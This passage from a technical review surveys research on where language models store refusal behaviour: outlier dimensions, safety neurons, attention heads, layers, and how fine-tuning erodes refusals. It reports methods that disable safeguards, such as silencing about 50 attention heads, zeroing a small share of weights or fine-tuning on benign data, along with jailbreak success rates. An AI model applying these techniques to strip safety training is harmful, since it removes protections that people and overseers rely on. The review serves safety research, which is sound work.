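| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The result for averages holds in every row, but zeroing causes collapse in only some of them. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. They did find a weak tendency for models to degrade more if their massive activations appear suddenly in the first layers and vanish suddenly in the last.

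### How a constant can affect every behaviour

In the two-coordinate toy model, an outlier that carried no information still mattered because of normalization. A larger example shows how strong this effect can be. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and all the others 1. Its root-mean-square size is

√((1,000² + 4,095 × 1²) / 4,096) ≈ 15.7

After RMSNorm, the outlier is 64, and each of the other entries has shrunk from 1 to about 0.064. If we set the outlier to zero before RMSNorm, the root-mean-square size falls to almost exactly 1, so the other 4,095 entries stay at 1, nearly sixteen times larger than they were with the outlier present.

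Changing the outlier from 1,000 to 990 raises the other entries by only 1%, from 0.0639 to 0.0645. Replacing an outlier that varies by a few percent with its average has little effect because it makes a similarly small change.

Removing the outlier doesn't change the ratios between the thousands of ordinary entries, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts survives, but it reaches the next block at the wrong scale. Attention is particularly sensitive to this because its scores are products of a query and a key. If both grow 15.7 times, the score grows about 245 times. Two tokens whose scores differed by 0.02, and which got almost equal attention, would then differ by 4.9, and one would get about 134 times as much attention as the other. This would impair arithmetic and grammar as well as refusal.

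There is good evidence that trained models use outliers in this way. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* examines dimensions that are large on nearly every token, which it calls residual sinks. In one 24-billion-parameter model, where the residual sink was dimension 304, most of the learned gains applied after normalization were close to 1, but the gain for dimension 304 fell as low as 0.004. In the example above, a gain of 0.004 would cut the outlier from 64 to about 0.26, only four times an ordinary entry. The large value therefore shrinks the other entries during normalization, and the gain then removes most of the large value itself.

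A dimension can be both a residual sink and the site of a massive activation. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the activation in dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens. But in the two LLaMA2 models, the two types of outlier never shared a dimension.

*A Unified View* also tested whether models could learn without large values. Capping activations at 100 throughout training made a 2-billion-parameter model diverge, while a cap of 1,000 raised its final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. With gated attention, the model could train even under a cap of 10, which raised the loss by 0.003. Replacing normalization with DynamicTanh, which prevents any entry from rescaling the others, raised the loss by 0.26. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no such increase when they made the same replacement in a 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling by outliers may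 therefore be one convenient solution among several, but removing the outlier will break a model that has learned to rely on it.

### Deleting a whole dimension

Roh and colleagues deleted entire dimensions rather than single values. They set one dimension at a time to zero on every token after every layer, and measured accuracy on 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

Deleting a single dimension, chosen for each subject as the one whose deletion did the most harm, lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across subjects from 73.3% to 22.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-way questions. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 42.0%. Deleting the dimension ranked hundredth by harm from deletion lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points in Qwen and 2.3 points in Gemma.

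These figures somewhat overstate the typical damage, because the worst of thousands of dimensions, each tested on 50 questions, will look bad partly by chance. But Roh and colleagues also ranked dimensions by activation size, using a separate set of questions. Deleting the largest dimension lowered Qwen's score by 38 points and deleting the second-largest lowered it by 50, so chance explains little of the collapse. Deleting Gemma's largest dimension lowered its score by 11 points. About 89% of the ten dimensions whose deletion hurt Gemma's score most were among the 100 with the largest activations, compared with the 4% expected by chance.

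Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, also removed whole dimensions, but used random dimensions as a control. Li held the three most extreme dimensions of GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B at a fixed value, either zero or the median for that layer, throughout each model.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention to first token before | Attention to first token after |
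|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 55% | 55% |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 | 9.2 | 64% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 68% | 5% |

Fixing three random dimensions instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. Llama's loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary equal probability. The test used only eight sequences of 128 tokens, but the effects are far too large for the small sample to matter much.

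In Llama, the attention sink depends on the three outlier dimensions. When they were removed, the attention that had gone to the first token spread across other tokens, though the shares going to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. In GPT-2 and Pythia, removing the outlier dimensions broke the models even though the sink remained, so maintaining attention sinks can't be the only reason models need these dimensions.

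Owen and colleagues found that zeroing GPT-2's massive activations left perplexity almost unchanged, which appears to conflict with Li's result. But they intervened at one layer and only on the tokens with massive values, while Li held three dimensions fixed on every token at every layer. Either later layers rebuild what a single intervention removes, or these dimensions also matter on ordinary tokens.

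Neither experiment on whole dimensions shows whether the dimensions carry information. Zeroing a dimension removes both its usual level and its variation. Li's median replacement probably removes the massive values too, since they occur on only a few tokens. Neither experiment fixed the dimension at its average for each type of token and then measured accuracy again, which is the test that separated level from information in massive activations. So the 51-point drop in Qwen could come entirely from disrupting normalization.

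### What outlier dimensions respond to

Roh and colleagues argue that large dimensions carry information, and that some detect topics. They looked at which tokens have the highest values in each dimension of Gemma 2 2B. Dimension 2106 is large on biological terms such as "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "glycerol", where it reaches 38 to 49. Dimension 1068 responds to words such as "the" and "is", and dimension 1645 to words about the format of the task, such as "Answer" and "questions".

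Their main example is the largest dimension, 334, which they describe as marking a text's topic and telling subjects apart. Of the 100 tokens with the highest values in biology questions, 84% were biological terms. In mathematics questions, 53% were mathematical. The raw values are less impressive:

| Token | Value of dimension 334 |
|---|---|
| Start marker | 2,044 |
| "The" as first word | 326 |
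| "biology" | 147.3 |
| "mathematics" | 146.6 |
| "Krebs" | 138 |
| "school" | 131 |
| "the" within a question | 121 |
| "?" | 116 |

The dimension's value is somewhat higher on topic words than on a question mark, so it varies with the text. But it is almost the same on "biology" and "mathematics", so a later layer couldn't use its value on those words to identify the question's subject. Most of the value is a fixed offset, with a content-dependent variation of perhaps 20% on top.

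Dimension 2106 is a better candidate for a topic detector, because its variance is 80 on biology questions and 34 on mathematics questions. A dimension could conceivably detect harm in the same way, but the published readings cover academic subjects. A dimension that responds to biology might also differ between harmful and harmless prompts simply because more of the harmful ones mention pathogens.

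Roh and colleagues also tested whether the damage from deleting a dimension is specific to a subject. They deleted dimensions that ranked highly for the subject being tested and, for comparison, dimensions of the same rank for another, randomly chosen subject. At rank 5, deleting the subject's own dimension lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the other subject's dimension. At rank 10, the drops were 3.4 and 1.8 points. This is modest evidence of specialisation, but the comparison starts at rank 3 and so leaves out the two dimensions that do the most damage. Dimension 334 ranks first for both biology and mathematics, so the most important outlier appears to be the least specialised.

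There is stronger evidence that an outlier can store the answer to a task a model has been trained on. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They defined an outlier as a dimension with at least five times the average variance. After fine-tuning, they classified each text only by whether its value on the highest-variance dimension was above or below a threshold.

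In GPT-2, this method was almost as accurate as the full model, averaging 79.7% compared with 81.9%. On film reviews, the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points. The method fell much further behind the full model in BERT (69.4% compared with 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% compared with 88.2%). Results also varied between tasks in the same model, as Pythia-410M lost no accuracy on one task but fell from 72% to 48% on another.

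This may be partly due to how Rudman and colleagues chose the dimension. Fine-tuning separates the two classes, which raises the variance of any dimension that encodes the class, so the dimension with the highest variance is likely to encode it. That can't be the full explanation for GPT-2, whose three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning. In that model, fine-tuning seems to have encoded the class in dimensions that were already outliers.

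Safety training also teaches a model something close to a yes-or-no decision. In principle, training could encode that decision in an existing outlier, as in GPT-2, or just as well elsewhere, as seems to have happened in BERT. Even in GPT-2, the threshold test shows only that the answer can be read from the outlier. Rudman and colleagues didn't delete the dimension to test whether the fine-tuned model depended on it.

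One comparison in a current chat model suggests that refusal does not depend mainly on an outlier dimension. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a single dimension accounted for 70% of the activation variance in a sample from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The paper measured how closely the refusal direction in the model's reasoning matches a direction for harm. The cosine similarity was 0.57 on raw activations and 0.49 after dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, which gives the outlier no more weight than any other dimension. If the outlier had caused the match, this scaling should have removed most of it.

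The same correction was necessary in Qwen2.5-7B, where dimension 458 accounts for 59% of the variance, and in Llama-3.1-8B, where dimension 788 accounts for 32%. Dimension 788 is also one of the three that Li fixed in Llama-3-8B. Separately trained models rarely share outliers, so this one probably comes from the same training run in both Llama versions.

### Prediction stability and jailbreaks

In a result that sounds directly related to safety, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that deleting massive activations makes a model's predictions much easier to disturb (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*). They searched for the most damaging small change to a model's input and recorded how many predictions stayed the same.

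| Model | Values set to zero | Predictions unchanged under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 59.4% | 63.5% |
| | 4 largest | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| | 4 random | 57.3% | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 6.6% | 41.2% |
| | 6 largest | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| | 6 random | 6.1% | 40.6% |

Fahradyan and colleagues attribute this to the effect of large activations on neurons. A large activation can push a neuron's input far from the point where the neuron switches on or off, so a small disturbance won't switch it. When they removed the four largest activations in the Shakespeare model, the number of switching points close to the data rose from 12 to 43. Normalization may also contribute. In the example with 4,096 entries, it shrinks a disturbance of 0.01 in an ordinary entry to 0.0006 when the outlier is present, but leaves it at 0.01 when the outlier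 is gone.

The attack adds small numbers to the vectors that represent the input tokens, which someone typing a prompt can't do. A jailbreak changes the words themselves, often completely, so these results don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. The two language models in the table predict the next token and have had no safety training, so they had no refusals for the deletion to remove. The deletion also cut their accuracy without any attack by about half or more, so it damaged the models generally as well as making them less stable.

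### What a safety-specific result would need

A literature search found no study that counted refusals after removing or fixing a model's outlier dimensions. Siu and colleagues measured refusals, but they masked entries of the refusal direction rather than the largest activations. *Surgery* (2026) compares attention sinks on harmful and refusal samples, but it examines attention heads rather than dimensions.

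A study that zeroes outlier dimensions would be evidence about safety only if refusals changed while general ability did not. This rules out the models that zeroing damages most, such as LLaMA2-7B, which can't produce sensible text, including refusals, once its massive activations are set to zero. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4 are much better candidates because zeroing raises their perplexity by only 11% and 2%, respectively. If zeroing does as little damage to their chat versions but stops them from refusing, general damage would be an unlikely explanation. The study should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

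Choosing a control is harder. As a control, most of the studies above deleted the same number of ordinary or random values, but zeroing a typical value of 0.2 changes an activation by only 0.2, while zeroing the largest value in LLaMA2-7B changes it by about 2,557. A better control would shift ordinary dimensions by the same total distance, or delete other outliers of similar size, as Roh and colleagues did when they swapped dimensions between subjects.

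It would also help to compare outlier removal with controls that damage the model equally, because refusal may simply be fragile. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In the 1.7B version, removing random directions raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 22% to 45%. Suppose that deleting an outlier raises perplexity by 10% and cuts refusals from 95% to 20%. The outlier has a special connection to refusal if another intervention that also raises perplexity by 10% leaves refusals at 90%, but not if that intervention cuts them to 25%.

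A positive result would need one more comparison, with the outlier fixed at its average on the tokens after the user's request. If refusals stayed low while general ability remained intact, refusal would depend on variation in that dimension.

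## Safety traced to neurons, attention heads and layers

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the neurons, attention heads and whole layers that write to the residual stream. Several report that a small share of these components produces most of the refusal behaviour. This is different from refusal depending on a few dimensions, because a single neuron can write to every dimension.

### Neurons have axes of their own

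A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. In most current models, neuron i multiplies two readings of its input x:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The block then adds aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. Training sets the vectors gᵢ, uᵢ and dᵢ, which stay fixed when the model runs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The input determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts dᵢ, and how much.

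Rotating the residual stream mixes its entries but leaves each neuron's activation aᵢ unchanged, because gᵢ, uᵢ and dᵢ rotate along with x. Mixing the neurons in the same way would change the model, because SiLU acts on each one separately.

Refusal can therefore be concentrated in a few neurons but spread across the stream's dimensions. Take a stream with 2,304 dimensions and a neuron whose vector dᵢ has length one and entries of equal size, about 0.02 each. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0 on harmless prompts and 10 on harmful ones. It then carries the whole signal, but it changes each dimension by only about 0.2. Conversely, 10,000 neurons that each add 0.01 to the same dimension would together add 100 to it.

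### Neurons that safety training changes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, then used DPO to make them safer. DPO could only multiply each neuron's activation by a learned factor, so the neurons kept their meaning. The researchers ran each model on the same text before and after DPO and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed.

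To test the top-ranked neurons, the researchers had the earlier model write answers while they replaced those neurons' activations, token by token, with the safer model's. Overwriting about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of each model's total, recovered over 90% of the safer model's performance on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests. Overwriting the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

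The 90% figure somewhat overstates the effect. In Gemma, a scoring model gave the earlier version −8.2, the overwritten version −12.6 and the safer version −13.6, where lower is safer. The score of −12.6 is 93% of −13.6, but the earlier version's score was already 60% of it. The next table shows how much of the gap between the earlier and safer versions the 20,000 neurons closed, calculated from the published scores.

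| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

These effects are still large for so few neurons. But the control is weaker than it looks, because safety training had changed the random neurons less, so overwriting them also changed the model less. A stricter control would overwrite enough low-ranked neurons to produce the same total change.

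The neurons don't seem to be reserved for safety. Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the models to be more helpful and found that about 15,000 of the neurons that mattered most for safety were also among those that mattered most for helpfulness. Giving these shared neurons their activations from the helpful copies made the safe models more helpful and less safe. The top safety neurons in Llama 2 promote food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but no words related to safety.

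The share of a model that counts as safety-relevant also depends on the unit measured and the method used. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites several studies that put this share below 1% of all parameters.

### Attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for refusal in attention instead. They scored each head by how far its output o, at the last token of a harmful prompt, points along the refusal direction r:

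score = |o · r| / ‖r‖

They then silenced the highest-scoring heads while the model answered 50 harmful requests. With about 50 of its 1,024 heads silenced, Llama 3 began to give detailed harmful answers. In Llama 2, some heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers, ranked near the top for every request.

The main results don't include a control that silences random heads. Silencing many heads also does general damage. With 200 heads silenced, 46% of Qwen 7B's answers were vague or confused, and around that point the models' answers often became very short or incoherent. With 50 heads silenced, none of Qwen's answers were vague or confused, so the results for smaller numbers of heads are more convincing.

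Outlier dimensions could also distort the ranking. The score uses only harmful prompts, so if r has even a small entry on an outlier dimension, a head that writes strongly to that dimension on every prompt could rank highly without responding to harm. Scoring heads by the difference between harmful and harmless prompts would remove this constant contribution.

Huang and colleagues also tried to spread refusal over more heads. They gave the models further safety training and silenced a random half of the heads whenever the training example was a harmful request. When they then silenced the top-ranked heads, harmful answers increased much more slowly than in the original models. Four jailbreak methods had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time on the original models. After the training, they succeeded at most 8% of the time, except for one that reached 21% on Qwen2. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2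 points.

Because the comparison was with the original models, some of the resistance to jailbreaks may come from the additional safety training rather than from silencing heads. But the results suggest that a model can refuse reliably without depending on a few heads.

### Copying weights from a safety-trained model

Chen and colleagues trained only MLP blocks and Huang and colleagues silenced only attention heads, so neither study shows which matters more. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, compared MLP blocks with attention heads by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, using one pair based on Qwen and another based on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each hybrid on requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

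On 100 such requests in the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. On sets of 30 requests, MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in both pairs. The difference is partly due to size, since MLP blocks hold about four times as many weights as attention blocks in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen model.

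Attention weights also matter. At least 31 of the 100 refusals didn't return with either transplant alone, so they probably depend on attention and MLP weights together. The MLP transplant also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests that the original model had answered.

Zong and colleagues then copied MLP weights four layers at a time, always adding the group that restored the most refusals. They ran six searches, using three sets of requests for each of the two model pairs, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six. However, this group led by only one refusal in four of the searches, and in the other two it tied with other groups and won on a secondary criterion. The searches within a pair aren't independent, because they used the same two models. If each pair had one group that always came first, that group would be the same for both pairs by chance about one time in eight.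 On the larger set, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and the next best group restored 11.

The groups also affect one another. In the larger test, adding layers 16 to 19, which had restored no more than 7 refusals on their own, raised the total from 13 to 29. In one of the smaller tests, adding the last group lowered the total from 24 to 19. The number of refusals a group restores on its own is therefore not its share of the total.

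Siu and colleagues found that attention blocks made the largest single contributions to the refusal direction, which may seem to contradict the results for MLP blocks. Both could be true if MLP blocks compute a signal about harm and attention blocks pass it along. Safety training might then mainly change the computation in MLP blocks, while attention blocks still contribute much of the refusal direction.

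### The training method changes the pattern

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse: imitating good answers, imitating answers that first reason about safety, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much individual attention heads and MLP blocks contribute to refusal.

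In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after plain imitation training, and it worked against refusal. When reasoning was added, the MLP block in layer 31 dominated. ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, all the measured parts had a similar effect after imitation or ORPO, but training with reasoning made their effects less even. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods.

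The concentration of refusal depends on both the model and the training method, so a count from one chat model may not apply to another. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazemi and colleagues, which found that refusal in each of several models depends heavily on a single neuron.

Their comparison between training methods isn't perfectly controlled. ORPO needs paired answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for the other methods. The measurements are also noisy. When the researchers ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

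The studies also disagree about which layers matter. Nguyen and colleagues found the largest effects in late layers, Zong and colleagues favoured layers 8 to 11, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found safety heads mainly in early layers. Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Swapping the whole residual stream at a late layer also swaps everything earlier layers have added to it, so the effect tends to grow with depth regardless of where the model first detects harm. Copying weights, by contrast, shows where safety training made changes that matter.

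### Why removing one part often does little

Other results suggest that refusal is redundant across heads and layers. In Gemma, Nguyen and colleagues steered a single influential head towards refusal and saw little reduction in harmful answers, which they attribute to other heads compensating. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing each layer's own refusal direction suppresses refusal just as well when layer 12 is left out, even though layer 12's direction is the most effective on its own.

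Intervening on every layer except layer 12 shows that the intervention works without that layer, but not that refusal would survive if a researcher removed the direction only there.

Redundancy and concentration are compatible because the residual stream sums the outputs of the model's components. Suppose ten blocks each add 2 units along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total is above 12. Removing any one block lowers the total from 20 to 18, and the model still refuses. Removing any four lowers it to 12, and refusals stop. One researcher could report that no single block is necessary, and another that disabling four blocks defeats the model's safety training. Both would be right, although the four disabled blocks would be no more important than the other six.

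Disabling refusal and rebuilding it can also take different numbers of components. In the example, removing four blocks stops refusals, but a model with none of these blocks would need seven added before it refused. Huang and colleagues disabled refusal in models that had it, while Chen and colleagues and Zong and colleagues rebuilt it in models that lacked some or all of it, so we should expect their numbers to differ even if they had studied the same model.

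### Are neurons the right unit?

A list of safety neurons is more useful if each neuron has an identifiable function, but for years many interpretability researchers doubted that neurons do. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to unrelated inputs, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one vision model. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. On that view, safety neurons may contribute to a safety-related direction without having a distinct safety function.

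Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimates that about 90% of these cases in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The exact figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the overall argument a working hypothesis.

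Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the word "John" in response to two questions that look unrelated, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about a password cracker called John the Ripper.

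Models also appear to use few neurons at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

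But a small share of neurons can still be a large number. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Neurons with clear functions would make it easier to find out how a model refuses, but refusal could still use many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. Refusal could work the same way. The food and bracket neurons that Chen and colleagues found might have clear functions that affect safety only indirectly.

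For outlier dimensions, whether the residual stream uses superposition matters more than whether neurons do, and there is less disagreement about the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as mixing several features, but they also think the stream has to fit many features into few dimensions.

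Neurons in Llama 2 7B can hardly avoid sharing dimensions, because about 350,000 of them write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is about 86 neurons per dimension, so they couldn't each have their own even if every neuron had only one function. The 20,000 safety neurons alone outnumber the dimensions by almost five to one.

### From neurons back to outlier dimensions

None of these localisation results shows that refusal is aligned with outlier dimensions. Rotating the models would remove their outlier dimensions but leave the results almost unchanged, as long as both models in a pair were rotated the same way. Results from steering along whole directions would also be almost unchanged.

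Safety neurons could still depend on outliers, because their input is the residual stream after normalization. In the earlier example with one entry of 1,000, removing that entry made the others nearly 16 times larger. When a neuron's gate value is large and positive, its output is roughly the product of two values that would each grow by this factor, so the output could become about 250 times larger. This would disrupt safety neurons, but also most others.

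Two fairly simple experiments would connect the two lines of research. One is to multiply each safety neuron's change in activation by the vector that neuron writes, add up the results in each layer, and check whether the total is unusually large in the outlier dimensions. Many neurons may write strongly to those dimensions, so the control should be an equally large change in other neurons from the same layer.

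The other test is to fix the outlier dimensions at their average for each type of token and see whether the safety neurons still respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. If they do, the difference doesn't come from variation in the outliers. If they stop while other neurons respond as usual, that would be the first good evidence that safety neurons depend on outlier dimensions to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

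## What fine-tuning shows about where safety is stored

Developers often adapt a chat model to a new task by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless. This fragility would make sense if refusal depended on a few outlier dimensions, because training would only have to disturb those few, but refusals can also be fragile for other reasons. Attempts to protect the parts of a model that seem to matter most for refusal have had mixed results.

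### How much safety fine-tuning removes

The amount of safety lost in fine-tuning varies widely, even for one model. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, found that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, lowered its refusal rate on 550 harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a similar collection, and it gave harmful answers to only 3% of harmful requests. That figure rose to 40% when 5% of the training examples were harmful.

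Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, also used Alpaca, but counted 94% of harmful requests as answered after training on 100 examples. Part of the gap between this figure and Tan and colleagues' probably comes from scoring. Wei and colleagues counted a request as answered if the response contained no typical refusal phrase, while Tan and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers.

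Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B to give formulaic refusals, then continued training on harmless data. The share of harmful answers rose from 49% to 75% in Qwen and from 24% to 87% in Mistral. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that the answer format, statements about the model's identity and role-play in harmless training data can each raise or lower safety.

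### What concentration in a few dimensions predicts

If a few outlier dimensions stored refusal behaviour, fine-tuning that removed more refusals should change those dimensions more, and preventing that change should preserve refusals.

Fine-tuning changes weights, while a dimension is an entry in the activations, so testing this requires matching each dimension to its weights. Dimension k corresponds to one row in every matrix that writes to the residual stream and one column in every matrix that reads from it. In Llama 2 7B, each dimension therefore accounts for 1/4,096 of the weights in the transformer blocks. The two dimensions with massive activations and the ten *LLM.int8()* outlier dimensions together account for about 0.3%.

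The obvious experiment is to freeze those rows and columns at their original values during fine-tuning. The activations could still change, because a frozen row's output depends on inputs that other weights produce. Nobody appears to have tried this experiment, but researchers have frozen much larger sets of weights.

### Freezing safety-critical weights

Wei and colleagues looked in Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusal but not for general ability. They call these "neurons", but they mean single weights, not hidden units. They scored each weight by

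score = |Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

where L is the model's loss on a set of answers. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They scored the weights once on refusals and once on ordinary answers, then kept those that ranked highly only for refusals.

Setting fewer than 3% of Llama 2 7B's weights to zero made the model answer nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. Still, 3% is about 200 million weights, which is small only relative to the whole model.

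The weights that scored highest for refusal also mattered for other behaviour. When Wei and colleagues removed them without first excluding those important for ordinary answers, general accuracy fell to about 35%. Outliers may partly explain this overlap. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is the weight's input xⱼ multiplied by the gradient at its output. A weight with a very large input will therefore tend to score highly on both refusals and ordinary answers, and the method will then exclude it. The 3% may leave out the weights applied to outlier dimensions because of how the method selects weights.

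Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca with the highest-scoring safety weights frozen. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
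| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

When fine-tuning used 50 or more examples, freezing nearly half of the weights made no difference. If fine-tuning removed refusals by overwriting a small set of weights, freezing should have helped preserve them. The result also counts against the paper's own suggestion that safety is fragile because so few weights are critical for it.

Freezing did help when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples, but this may be because a model with two-thirds of its weights fixed learns less from them, whichever weights are fixed. The comparison doesn't include freezing random weights, which would have tested whether the chosen weights were important for safety.

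### Why the freezing result is not decisive

Wei and colleagues may have frozen the wrong weights. Their score estimates the effect of changing one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination.

Their method also ranks weights within each row of a matrix. In matrices that write to the residual stream, each row writes to one dimension, so the ranking selects the same share of weights from every dimension. If they used this ranking for the freezing test, freezing 48% of the weights left about half of each dimension's weights free to change. The experiment is therefore good evidence against safety being stored in a small set of individual weights, but it didn't freeze all the weights that write to any one dimension.

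Wei and colleagues suggest another explanation: fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. This is easy because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose the frozen weights add 20 units along the refusal direction for a harmful request, and the model refuses when the total is above 12. If the other weights learn to add −10, the total falls to 10 and the model answers, even though the frozen weights still add 20.

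An outlier dimension could likewise keep its signal about harm while fine-tuning changes later layers so that they no longer use it. So if freezing weights fails to preserve refusals, that is only weak evidence about where refusal is stored. Success would be stronger evidence, especially if freezing an equal number of other weights did not preserve refusals.

### Protecting directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested directions in weight space with random controls. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the strongest directions in the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the resulting weight change along those directions.

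Removing the supposed safety directions made the model both less harmful and worse at mathematics. If the directions were specific to safety, its mathematical ability should not have fallen. Compared with removing random directions, removing these reduced mathematical ability more and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training has a large effect in these directions whatever it teaches.

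SafeLoRA, a method that projects fine-tuning changes onto directions from safety training, has had mixed results. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that it kept refusals at 95.5% in the Dolly experiment, compared with 82.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But Tan and colleagues found that it lowered the share of harmful answers only from 40% to 37% when 5% of the training data were harmful.

Constraining activations seems to work better. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning, most sharply in the first pass through the data. The paper's method penalises changes in the training examples' activations along the original refusal direction. The penalty reduced the loss of safety without hurting performance on the new task, and it worked better when it was strong early in training.

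This penalty might succeed where freezing failed because it applies to the total along the refusal direction. In the example above, a new pathway that writes −10 would change that total and incur the penalty. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) combines constraints on weights and activations.

Anchoring works, which supports the prediction that protecting a representation preserves refusals. But it supports this only for a direction, because the penalty uses a dot product, which would be the same in a rotated model with no outlier dimensions.

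### Do outlier dimensions change during fine-tuning?

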